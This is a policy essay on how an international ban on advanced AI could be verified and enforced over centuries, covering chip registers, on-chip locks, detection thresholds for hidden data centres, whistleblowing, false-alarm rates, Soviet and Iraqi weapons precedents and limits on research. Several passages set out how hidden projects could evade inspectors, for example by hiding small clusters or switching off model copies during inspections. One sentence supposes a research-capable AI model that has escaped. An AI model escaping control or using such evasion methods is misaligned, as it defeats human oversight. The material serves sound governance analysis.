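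Reliable on-chip locks would make dismantling less necessary. If chips stopped working unless they regularly received permission from abroad, a government that expelled the inspectors could not use its chips until its engineers broke the lock. Those engineers could prepare for years beforehand with chips in their own laboratories, so the lock would have to be very hard to break. Until such a lock exists, it is sensible to keep only as many chips running as existing services need and to hold production near the replacement rate. A society that intended its ban to last for centuries should then plan to phase out the remaining chips unless the locks prove reliable.

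### What changes over centuries

AI chips last several years, though Epoch AI notes that people dispute the exact figure. If the average life were five years, the entire stock would have to be replaced 60 times during a 300-year ban, and every delivery would be a new opportunity for theft.

Wear also limits how many chips thieves could accumulate. Suppose the world kept 20 million H100-equivalents and replaced 4 million a year. If 0.1% of the new ones were stolen, thieves would gain 4,000 a year, but after five years the oldest stolen chips would be failing as fast as new ones arrived. The hidden stock would level off at about 20,000, which could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in roughly 19 months. If 3% were stolen, it would level off at 600,000, and the same run would take less than three weeks. The rate of theft therefore matters more than how long the ban has lasted, as long as hidden chips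 wear out and nobody makes new ones in secret.

Chip factories may spread, and that would be harder to undo. Barnett raises the speculative possibility of a new manufacturing method that doesn't need today's enormous plants. He thinks it unlikely in the near term, but 300 years would leave time for several such changes. The estimate that rebuilding the industry would take a decade is also based on present technology. Engineers in 2250 might have much better tools for making precise machines of every kind, and the breakout time after dismantling could then fall to a few years without anyone breaking a rule.

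Ordinary computers could become a problem much sooner. According to the same page on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, AI chips perform tens to thousands of times better than standard computers on AI work. If the gap is a thousandfold and ordinary computers double in speed every three years, a desktop computer would match an H100 after 30 years, and an office with 17 of them would exceed the draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster. Officials could then inspect every office, or raise the limit and let private groups own what had once been a dangerous amount of computing power. But if better algorithms had reduced the number of chips a dangerous system needs, the limit might have to fall.

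The draft restricts research into better AI chips and could extend this to consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. It doesn't restrict sales of other advanced chips between members. Barnett and colleagues list limiting sales of personal computers and gaming chips as a possible measure but rate its readiness "low". They hope to exempt consumer machines unless dangerous models have spread or need very little computing power. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

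A government could regulate what factories make instead of watching people's computers. It could cap the speed and memory of every chip on sale, and the speed of the connections between machines. Most people could live with the computers of 2026, but the caps would hold back weather forecasting, engineering and science. Officials could license larger computers for these purposes and inspect them as they would AI data centres. The caps would have to start well before ordinary machines became dangerous, because otherwise the government would have to recall hundreds of millions of legally bought computers.

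## Detecting secret projects

Registers, seals and factory inspections control only the chips that governments know about. A secret project would use other chips, such as ones hidden before the count, stolen from deliveries, or never reported by a government. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) compares 28 ways of checking that nobody is doing forbidden AI research. It describes secret data centres as the hardest problem, because people could use them both to test ideas and to run AI systems that do the research.

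### What a hidden project needs

Inspectors can't search every building, so they have to look for traces of the things that a large project needs.

| Need | Traces | Why the traces may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Gaps between production records and registers; deals on the black market | Records end with the last honest buyer |
| Electricity | A heavy load that barely changes between day and night | Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories have similar loads |
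| Cooling | Cooling towers or large chillers on the roof or beside the building | Small sites use ordinary air conditioning |
| Skilled people | Experts who change jobs or stop publishing; staff who talk | AI systems may take over much of the work |
| Money | Big purchases and salaries with no product to explain them | Governments have secret budgets |
| Communications | Heavy data traffic between sites; messages that spies intercept | A single site that stays offline sends very little |

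A secret project can sometimes be detected by what disappears from public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He inferred that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin about it. Barnett thinks recruiting top AI researchers into a secret programme could be similarly hard to hide, because there are so few of them.

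Electricity use is a good clue to the largest sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. A power company would notice a customer of that size, but a state could generate that much power itself with reactors like those on some aircraft carriers. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. At that rate, the power needed for a given amount of computing would fall tenfold in five years, unless the ban also stopped people from developing better chips.

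A site may be easier to find while people are building or repairing it than while it is running. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. It found that heat sensors would probably miss such a site except in shallow, calm water. But the builders would need pressure vessels, which come from a small number of well-known shipyards, and power cables, which perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay. They would also need constant access for repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. An unusual location therefore makes a project harder to see from above but gives more outsiders a chance to notice it, and the paper concludes that the sea is a comparatively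 unlikely hiding place.

### How small a site can inspectors find?

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate the size below which each detection method stops working. The table gives their estimates for undisguised sites. They assume about one kilowatt per chip, somewhat less than Epoch AI's estimate.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Sign visible from above | Data centres with at least this much power |
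|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment far too large for the building | About 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | None; the site fits in a 12-metre container | About 10,000 to 30,000 |

The smallest sites also resemble millions of ordinary businesses that use about as much electricity. In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 chips depends on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a state that disguised its data centre would be harder to catch. The two researchers can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

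They also estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Researchers using public sources have matched 15.7 million of about 20 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If governments tracked every new chip once the ban began, they would need to search for the missing ones only once, at the start, and those chips would gradually wear out. In practice, some new chips would probably go missing too, so the search would continue at a lower level.

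### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes six layers of verification, so that one can catch what another misses. It covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Three layers use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

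Most of the technology is meant for chips that owners have declared. A power sensor in a registered data centre does not help find an unregistered one. The technology can help with hidden sites in only two ways. On-chip locks could make stolen chips useless, and inspectors could track chips from factory to scrapyard.

Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. If 0.1% of registered chips had secretly gone missing, inspectors who asked to see 3,000 chips chosen at random from the register would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that the owner couldn't produce. The same sample size works whether the register lists one million chips or 20 million. But sampling can't detect chips that were never registered, and a society acting after a disaster would start with many of those. Those chips would also lack reliable locks. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small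 budgets have broken leading chip companies' security features, and that secure locks might require replacing millions of chips.

In its early years, the search for hidden sites would depend mainly on people who knew about them. Many people would know something about a large site, including builders, guards, repair staff, suppliers, accountants and lawyers as well as researchers. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named more than 1,200 to its Gemini models. If each of 300 people independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting the project each year, there would be a 78% chance of at least one report within a year.

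People are more likely to report secret projects if doing so is safe and worthwhile. Scher points to an American financial regulator that gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Because governments may monitor their citizens' computers and phones, Baker and colleagues propose that staff regularly visit a building that foreign inspectors control. Every visit would last equally long, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. A government would have to agree to this, but a refusal would give its rivals a reason to investigate.

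Satellite images, financial audits and suppliers' records are only supplements in this scheme, because a determined cheat could get around each of them. They are still useful because evading them usually takes more money and more accomplices. Baker and colleagues also stress that a cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected, so perfect monitoring of declared chips would achieve little if inspectors could not find the undeclared ones.

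### Why a copied model is harder to find

Someone who has a copy of a dangerous model doesn't need to train one. About thirteen H100s could run the copy, using no more electricity than a small business, so investigators would have no large building to photograph and no unusual supplier to question. The owner could also keep separate copies in different buildings, switch them off during an inspection and start them again afterwards.

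Few people need to know about it, either. If each person involved has a 0.5% chance of reporting the project within a year, the chance that someone does so falls from 78% with 300 people to 2.5% with five. Baker and colleagues exclude small-scale use of advanced models from their scheme, and doubt that the layers that depend on people would work for such use.

The copy might run in a registered data centre rather than in a hidden building. If sensors in a centre with 100,000 chips can account for 99% of the computing, the other 1% would be enough to run more than 70 copies of the model. Only close inspection of what each chip is doing could rule this out, and the technology to do that isn't ready.

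A small hidden project would still be limited in its ability to build a more powerful AI. Scher notes that many ideas for improving AI work in small experiments but fail in larger ones, so a serious research programme needs more chips and becomes easier to detect. A model running on thirteen chips could propose a thousand improvements without being able to test the important ones. But experts disagree about how much a shortage of chips would slow automated research. If it would slow research a great deal, the project will eventually have to grow large enough for inspectors to see. Otherwise, the project could stay small and find ways to train the next model on the chips it already has.

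### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, shows the weakness of a ban without inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union, one of the three governments that held the treaty's official text, had a veto there.

In 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership founded Biopreparat. Officially it developed medicines and vaccines, and some of its institutes really did. It also worked with military laboratories to turn anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases into weapons. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites.

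Other governments got a strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions the next year, but Western scientists disagreed about the evidence, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible. He could not investigate on site until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. His team then showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

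In October 1989 a defector revealed that the Soviet biological weapons programme was far larger than Western intelligence agencies had believed. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, went to the British authorities while on a business trip to Paris. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, where their hosts evaded questions and denied everything. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, who had helped deceive the visitors, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Russia has never opened its main military laboratories for biological research to foreign inspectors.

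The Soviet Union therefore hid the scale of a huge violation for more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. This weakens the case for relying on whistleblowers. If 30,000 people worked on the programme during those years, Pasechnik was one defector in about 420,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 300 staff would produce one defector about every 1,400 years. The comparison is crude, since many employees knew only their own small part and most had no opportunity to speak to a foreigner, but a police state can create those conditions again. The assumed 0.5% chance of reporting might suit an open society, or a country that allowed the regular visits Baker and colleagues propose, but it would be far too high for a closed one.

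### Iraq's undeclared nuclear work

Inspectors could see only a small part of Iraq's nuclear work. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear fuel. Inspectors came about twice a year to Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, but in practice they visited only places where Iraq had declared nuclear material.

After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly began trying to enrich uranium, which means increasing the proportion of the rare form that can be used in a bomb. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, the site of the bombed reactor, in buildings that inspectors didn't enter. Iraq put much of its effort into calutrons, machines that separate uranium with enormous magnets. The United States had used calutrons to make material for the Hiroshima bomb, but later abandoned them as inefficient and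 published much of the technology. Western analysts weren't looking for them. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors eventually found more than twenty.

Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War allowed inspectors to uncover its secret uranium enrichment programme. In April the Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere in the country. An Iraqi defector described the calutrons, machines used to enrich uranium, and satellites photographed large round objects that matched his account. In June inspectors followed and photographed a convoy carrying some of the equipment away, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in July. In September inspectors found documents on bomb design, and Iraqi forces kept them in a car park for four days to stop them leaving with the papers.

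In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted that in 1990 it had also started a crash programme to build a bomb from its declared reactor fuel. The inspectors had counted this fuel regularly, but Iraq had planned to use it between their visits.

The IAEA tightened its rules in response. In 1992 its board confirmed that the agency could demand inspections at undeclared sites. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that about 140 countries have brought into force. Countries that accept it have to declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces for dust, in which a few particles of enriched uranium may reveal work that ended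 years earlier. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

An AI inspectorate could copy nearly all of these rules, but it would have no equivalent of the dust sample. Once the owners have removed the disks, a room full of chips holds little evidence of which models it ran. Inspectors would have to arrive while the forbidden work was going on or find records of it, so short-notice inspections would matter even more than they do for uranium.

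Inspectors would also need governments willing to demand inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and that member can't refuse. Scher points out that nobody has ever used this right. A government that demands a search and finds nothing embarrasses itself and probably reveals something about its spies. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. This would spread the blame for a mistake, but it would also give the host more chances to learn that inspectors were coming.

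### Is AI more like nuclear or biological weapons?

Training an advanced model currently resembles making a nuclear weapon more than making a biological one, because it requires rare equipment from a few factories, a large industrial site, and a lot of power. Running a copied model is more like keeping a biological weapon, because a model file, like a pathogen sample, is tiny and easy to reproduce, and the equipment needed is the same as in thousands of legitimate workplaces.

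The comparison with nuclear weapons offers limited reassurance, because Iraq hid a large industrial nuclear programme from satellites, spies and visiting inspectors for about a decade, partly by using a method that experts considered obsolete. An AI project that expected no competition could also use old chips and inefficient methods. Inspectors should therefore look for any workable method, including ones no sensible company would choose.

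AI may be harder to detect than nuclear or biological weapons in one respect, because a successful training run needn't produce any outward sign. A nuclear test shakes the ground, and the accident at Sverdlovsk left victims whom doctors could examine. Scher also judges covert AI research harder to detect than past weapons programmes, since only the chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint. But AI chips can't be grown in a flask as a pathogen can, so even a group that has stolen a model still has to get its hardware from somewhere.

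Finding secret projects would become mostly like finding biological weapons work once a dangerous training run fitted into a site that inspectors couldn't distinguish from its neighbours. Suppose a run needs 100,000 chips today, and inspectors can reliably find sites with 10,000 or more. If better algorithms cut the number of chips needed threefold each year, a run would fall below that threshold in about two years. If the ban slowed the decline to 5% a year, this would take about 45 years, and it would take 135 years for the run to fit on 100 chips. Restricting research therefore also protects inspectors' ability to find secret projects. If a model that can do AI research has already escaped, however, inspectors would face the harder detection problem from the beginning.

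### When five methods are worth less than five

Several weak detection methods can be effective when combined. Suppose inspectors use five methods, each with a 20% chance of finding a given project in any year, and the methods succeed or fail independently. The chance that all five miss the project in a year is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance of finding it within one year is about 67%. The chance of missing it for three years is 0.8¹⁵, or about 4%, so the chance of finding it within three years is about 96%.

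Whether that is fast enough depends on how long the project takes. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about four months for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and inspectors would have only a 31% chance of finding it in that time. If they had also been looking during the two years before the run, while the owners gathered chips and prepared the building, the chance would rise to 93%.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the five methods succeed or fail independently. If they always succeeded or failed together, using all five would be no better than using one, and the chance of finding the project within three years would be 49%. The true chance is probably between 49% and the figure for independent methods. A well-run project is harder to detect by every method, because people who screen its staff carefully will also be careful about its purchases and communications.

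Suppose half of all secret projects are careless, and each method has a 35% chance of finding any given one in a year. The other half are disciplined, and each method has only a 5% chance of finding one. The average chance is still 20%.

| Projects | Found within 1 year | Found within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent methods, all projects alike | 67% | 96% |
| Careless half | 88% | 99.8% |
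| Disciplined half | 23% | 54% |
| Average of the two halves | 56% | 77% |
| Five methods that always succeed or fail together | 20% | 49% |

The average falls from 96% to 77%, but the change in which projects escape is more worrying. Nearly all the projects that survive for three years are disciplined, and these are probably also the most capable. An inspectorate that judged itself by the projects it had caught would be studying mostly careless ones, so it would overestimate how well its methods work.

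Inspectors can create a shared blind spot themselves. If the satellite analysts, the power analysts and the people who interview staff all start with the same list of suspicious sites, they will all miss any site that isn't on it. Separate teams in rival countries would cost more and duplicate much of the work, but they would be less likely to miss the same sites. For the same reason, adding a different kind of method is better than improving one that already works well. For example, a safe way for guards to report what they have seen would help more than a second satellite.

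### One real alarm in 1,100

Even an accurate test can produce almost nothing but false alarms when violations are very rare. Suppose that inspectors monitor 1,000 suspicious sites, which is within the estimated range for the number of data centres above 10 megawatts. Each year there is a 1% chance that one of the 1,000 hides a forbidden project. The inspectors' test has a 90% chance of raising an alarm at a site that hides a project and a 1% chance at a site that doesn't.

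In an average year there are 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 real alarms and almost exactly ten false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. The inspectors would investigate ten innocent sites every year and catch a real project about once in 111 years. If they extended the same test to 20,000 smaller sites, they would have about 200 false alarms a year.

Over a 40-year career, an inspector would deal with 400 false alarms, and there is a 70% chance that nobody in the inspectorate would see a real one in that time. Recruits would learn from colleagues who had never found a secret project, and whose own teachers probably hadn't either. They would get used to looking for the innocent explanation, since it had always been right. Governments would tire of paying for searches and apologising to the owners. A long series of reasonable judgements could weaken the inspections without anyone deciding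 to weaken them.

If tired inspectors became half as likely to notice a real project, they would still report ten false alarms and no violations in nearly every year, so their records would not reveal the problem. Suppose, pessimistically, that every project they miss succeeds and ends the ban. With a 90% chance of detection, the annual risk of failure from this source is 0.1%, and the ban has a 74% chance of lasting 300 years. Halving the chance of detection to 45% raises the annual risk to 0.55% and cuts the chance of lasting 300 years to 19%.

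A second test, independent of the first and equally accurate, would remove most of the false alarms, and about one in 13 of the remaining alarms would be real. After a third such test, nearly nine in ten would be. But each test also misses a tenth of the real projects, so all three would flag only 73% of them. Inspectors should therefore save the strongest measures for cases flagged by every test, but still respond to the others. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, then moving to a focused investigation, closer monitoring, and a temporary pause of the suspected cluster.

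Iraq also shows that a false alarm can lead to war. After the surprises of 1991, intelligence agencies had good reason to fear missing something again, and by 2002 the American and British governments were convinced that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of them in 1991 and kept few records, so it couldn't prove that they were gone. It had also spent years obstructing inspectors, which made it look guilty. An official British review later found that analysts had tended to overreact to their earlier mistakes. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 and found no stockpiles. A country that had secretly deleted a dangerous model would have the same trouble proving it, and would be in more danger than Iraq was if its rivals believed they had only weeks to act.

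The inspectorate could keep its staff alert by giving them imitation projects to find. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to the X-ray pictures their screeners examine. Governments could secretly set up, say, five imitation projects a year, with real chips and false paperwork but no forbidden model. If inspectors detected 90% of them, nearly a third of all alarms would lead to a discovery, and the inspectorate would know within a few years if its staff were getting worse. A few officials in each country would have to know which projects were imitations, and inspectors would need a way to confirm this afterwards, so that a government caught with a real project couldn't claim it was a drill.

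## Restricting research

Better training methods reduce the number of chips needed to build a dangerous system, so a limit on chips gradually becomes less effective if research continues. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research, though they call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea.

### How fast the methods improve

The usual estimate of algorithmic progress, a threefold saving in computation every year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an analysis of hundreds of models. It covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Estimates that include the later stages tend to be higher. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two-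 to sixfold, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports an estimate of about sixfold, and Barnett's range runs from threefold to sixtyfold. The range is hard to narrow because developers have published little about the computation they have used since 2024.

Progress also comes in jumps. Today's language models are built on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. According to Scher and colleagues, the 2024 analysis found that the transformer reduced the computing needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the same analysis's figure as 60-fold, and its own experiments suggest about 77-fold for training runs of the size common in 2017. The figures may differ partly because the transformer's advantage over older designs seems to grow with the size of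 the run.

### Sixteen chips over three centuries

The MIRI draft lets anyone keep a cluster of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At half its top speed, a 16-H100 cluster performs about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP a year. (Scher and colleagues' figure is about twice that, because they assume less precise arithmetic, which is faster.) If a forbidden system would need 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, the cluster falls short by a factor of 4,000. If better methods cut the FLOP needed by a factor of *g* each year and chips stay the same, a one-year run on the cluster will be enough after ln 4,000 ÷ ln *g* years.

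| Yearly improvement in methods | Where the rate comes from | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 60-fold | Top of Barnett's range | 2 |
| 10-fold | Highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list | 3.6 |
| 3-fold | The usual estimate | 7.5 |
| 10% | Assumed | 87 |
| 2.8% | Assumed | 300 |

The chip limit would protect people for 300 years only if progress stayed below about 2.8% a year. A threefold improvement each year is 200% growth, so the ban would have to stop nearly all progress.

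The 10²⁷ is a guess, but other guesses change the result less than one might expect.

| FLOP needed with today's methods | Years at 3-fold progress | Years at 10% progress | Fastest progress the limit can survive for 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 3.4 | 39 | 1.2% a year |
| 10²⁶ | 5.5 | 63 | 2.0% a year |
| 10²⁷ | 7.5 | 87 | 2.8% a year |
| 10²⁸ | 9.6 | 111 | 3.6% a year |

A violator who spread a training run over ten years instead of one would need only about a tenth as much hardware. A violator could also split the run among a hundred small clusters, and if they worked together perfectly, each would need only a hundredth of the hardware. This is why the MIRI draft also restricts research into training a model across many sites.

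The calculation also assumes that chips don't improve. If the sixteen chips were replaced by ones that were 2% faster each year, methods could improve by only 0.8% a year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows the same danger on a national scale. It models a pause between two rival countries whose total computing power keeps doubling every six months. A country six months behind its paused rival would need a year of cheating to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it began two years later. Gan's inputs are assumed for a scenario rather than measured, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them.

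Assuming steady progress is another simplification. Five discoveries, one every sixty years, would close a 4,000-fold gap without any other progress if each brought the 7.2-fold saving estimated for the transformer. If the transformer's saving was actually 77-fold, two such discoveries would be enough.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) concludes that developers with little computing power eventually catch up unless the progress they share with everyone else falls to zero. A ban that needs to last only a fixed time can tolerate shared progress only slightly above zero.

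### Would a ban slow the progress by itself?

The historical rates come from years when developers spent more and more on computing. If better methods depend on large experiments, a limit on chips would slow research even if no law restricted the research itself.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this idea by training small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. The 2024 analysis had found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In the small models, the improvements they tested produced a total gain of less than tenfold, and they estimate that including the ones they couldn't test would still leave it below a hundredfold. They then compared transformers with an older design at several sizes and found that the gap widened as the models grew. When they extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Two changes, the transformer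 and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, produced 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that limits on computing, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

That would help a ban, but the evidence is thin. The study's largest model had 29 million weights, while leading models have hundreds of billions, and the study leaves out the newer "reasoning" models, which compute for longer before they answer. The 2024 analysis also looked for gains that grow with scale in this way and judged them negligible.

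Even if Gundlach and colleagues are right about improvements that help only in large runs, the owner of the permitted cluster could use most of them. They take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the size of a run in 2023, and the cluster's sixteen H100s can do about 19 times that in a year.

Finding new methods may not take many chips either. Scher cites a 2025 study in which Barnett traced the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Some of those ideas presumably needed larger tests before anyone trusted them. But a researcher who could never run a large test would have good reason to look for methods that work on small machines, and those methods are the greatest threat to a ban.

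A ban would also reduce the number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort (people and the computing they use) has roughly tripled each year, about as fast as methods have improved. In their model, progress fades if effort stops growing, because further gains get harder to find.

A simple version of their model shows how much this could help. Let *A* be the efficiency of the methods and *R* the research effort, and suppose that *A* grows each year by an amount proportional to *R*^λ × *A*^(1−λ). The exponent λ measures how strongly discovery responds to effort. If methods were tripling in efficiency each year when the ban began, and effort then stayed at a fraction *e* of its old level, a 4,000-fold improvement would take

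(4,000^λ − 1) ÷ (λ × *e*^λ × ln 3) years.

| If doubling the effort speeds up discovery by | Years with effort unchanged | Years with effort cut to 10% | Years with effort cut to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (λ = 1) | 3,640 | 36,400 | 364,000 |
| 41% (λ = 0.5) | 113 | 358 | 1,133 |
| 23% (λ = 0.3) | 33 | 67 | 133 |

Scher's informal guess is that criminal penalties and stigma would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Under the middle row's assumptions, that reduction would keep the chip limit useful for three centuries. Under the bottom row's, the limit would fail well before then. Nobody knows which row is more accurate. The model also leaves out sudden jumps and research by AI systems, so all its time estimates may be too long.

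### What the draft would restrict

The MIRI draft restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, including methods that need much less computation. It also restricts research on training that is spread over many sites or designed to get around the compute thresholds, and on improving the design and manufacture of AI chips.

A research division within the treaty's technical body would sort the restricted topics into "controlled" and "prohibited". Governments would monitor controlled research and open it to the division for review. Nobody could do, fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, or supply the chips for it. The division could move topics from one class to the other as methods changed.

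It will often be unclear in advance which research falls under the restrictions. A statistician who wants a faster way to fit climate models may find one that also trains language models faster. The draft therefore asks each country to have an agency that keeps in touch with people in neighbouring fields, answers their questions, and gives them a secure place to report an accidental discovery. The statistician would need to trust that agency. If she could lose a career's work by reporting her discovery, she might keep quiet, or publish it before anyone asked.

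### Keeping track of the researchers

Researchers are easier to monitor than ideas because few of them can advance the most capable models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. They also cite David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to build a leading model. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge.

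What inspectors can do depends on those numbers. Suppose they interview each specialist twice a year and one team can manage 200 interviews a year. Fifty teams could cover 5,000 people, but ten million would require 100,000 teams. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and a representative of the researcher's own government could sit in to prevent abuse. Officials would also track where former AI researchers worked, because an obscure company employing a group of them would warrant a visit.

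Governments could also offer these specialists other work. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they wouldn't sell their skills abroad. AI researchers are used to far higher salaries, but there are so few of them that a similar scheme would cost far less than the chips.

The best way to enforce the restrictions depends on who might break them. Scher distinguishes secret state projects, established companies that mostly obey the law, and academics or small groups acting on principle. Whistleblowers and spies are the main hope for exposing state projects. Inspectors could station resident auditors in companies, as American regulators have done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Company researchers could register their plans in advance and submit papers for review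 before publication. Software could scan a company's code and report only signs of forbidden work, which would protect its other secrets, but inspectors would have to confirm that the software had scanned everything. Small groups may reveal themselves, because people who break a ban on principle often want to publish.

Inspectors could also stop a team from exploiting a secret discovery. A team may find a better method on eight chips but need a monitored data centre to exploit it. Inspectors at the centre would refuse any method that wasn't already on the approved list. This works only while the team needs the large centre, so it protects the ban much better in its early years than later on.

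The small number of experts is less reassuring for the same reason. They know how to train enormous models, but someone who discovers how to train a dangerous model on sixteen chips might come from the tens of millions instead. Scher and colleagues accept that work on a completely different approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

### Nuclear secrets

Physicists have tried to keep dangerous research secret before. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked colleagues to withhold their results on nuclear fission, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. By 1940 American physicists had agreed to hold back such papers, but the lack of publications alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov that the research had become secret.

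In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress made all data on making atomic weapons or producing their fuel automatically secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released them. Lawyers call such information "born secret", because the rule applies even to a private citizen who works it out alone. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. A similar law for AI would raise the same question.

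Secrecy slowed the spread of bomb designs but did not prevent independent discovery. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory had a few young physicists with no access to secrets design a bomb from public sources. Within about three years they had a design that experts thought would work. They could not have built it without plutonium, and controlling nuclear materials has protected the world far more than restricting knowledge of the physics.

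Better bomb designs need less plutonium, but they still need kilograms of it, so controls on the material still work after an idea leaks. Nobody knows of a similar minimum number of chips for AI. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than AI models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. A leaked idea about AI can therefore make the chip controls useless.

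### Pauses in biology

Biologists have stopped dangerous work voluntarily, though never for long. In July 1974 a group of leading scientists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Researchers generally complied. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with guidelines that still prohibited the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. Regulators relaxed the rules over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

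Later pauses concerned gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. In January 2012, after two teams had made bird flu transmissible between ferrets, flu researchers announced a halt that was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year. In October 2014 the American government stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It exempted some projects within months and replaced the pause with case-by-case review in December 2017. The funding pause did not bind private or foreign laboratories.

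All these pauses worked partly because the scientists expected to resume their work, knew each other, depended on a few funders and had not yet built an industry on the forbidden experiments. Asilomar is good evidence that a profession can halt experiments for seven months while it writes rules, but it offers little evidence that researchers would obey a ban they expected to last beyond their lifetimes.

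### Free inquiry and safety research

A government that reads researchers' drafts, questions them about their work and follows their careers could easily use those powers against its critics. Scher warns of political repression, the suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance. Secrecy rules have also spread to useful work before. Until 1996 the United States classed encryption, which people now rely on for online banking, as a munition and used export rules to hold back its private development.

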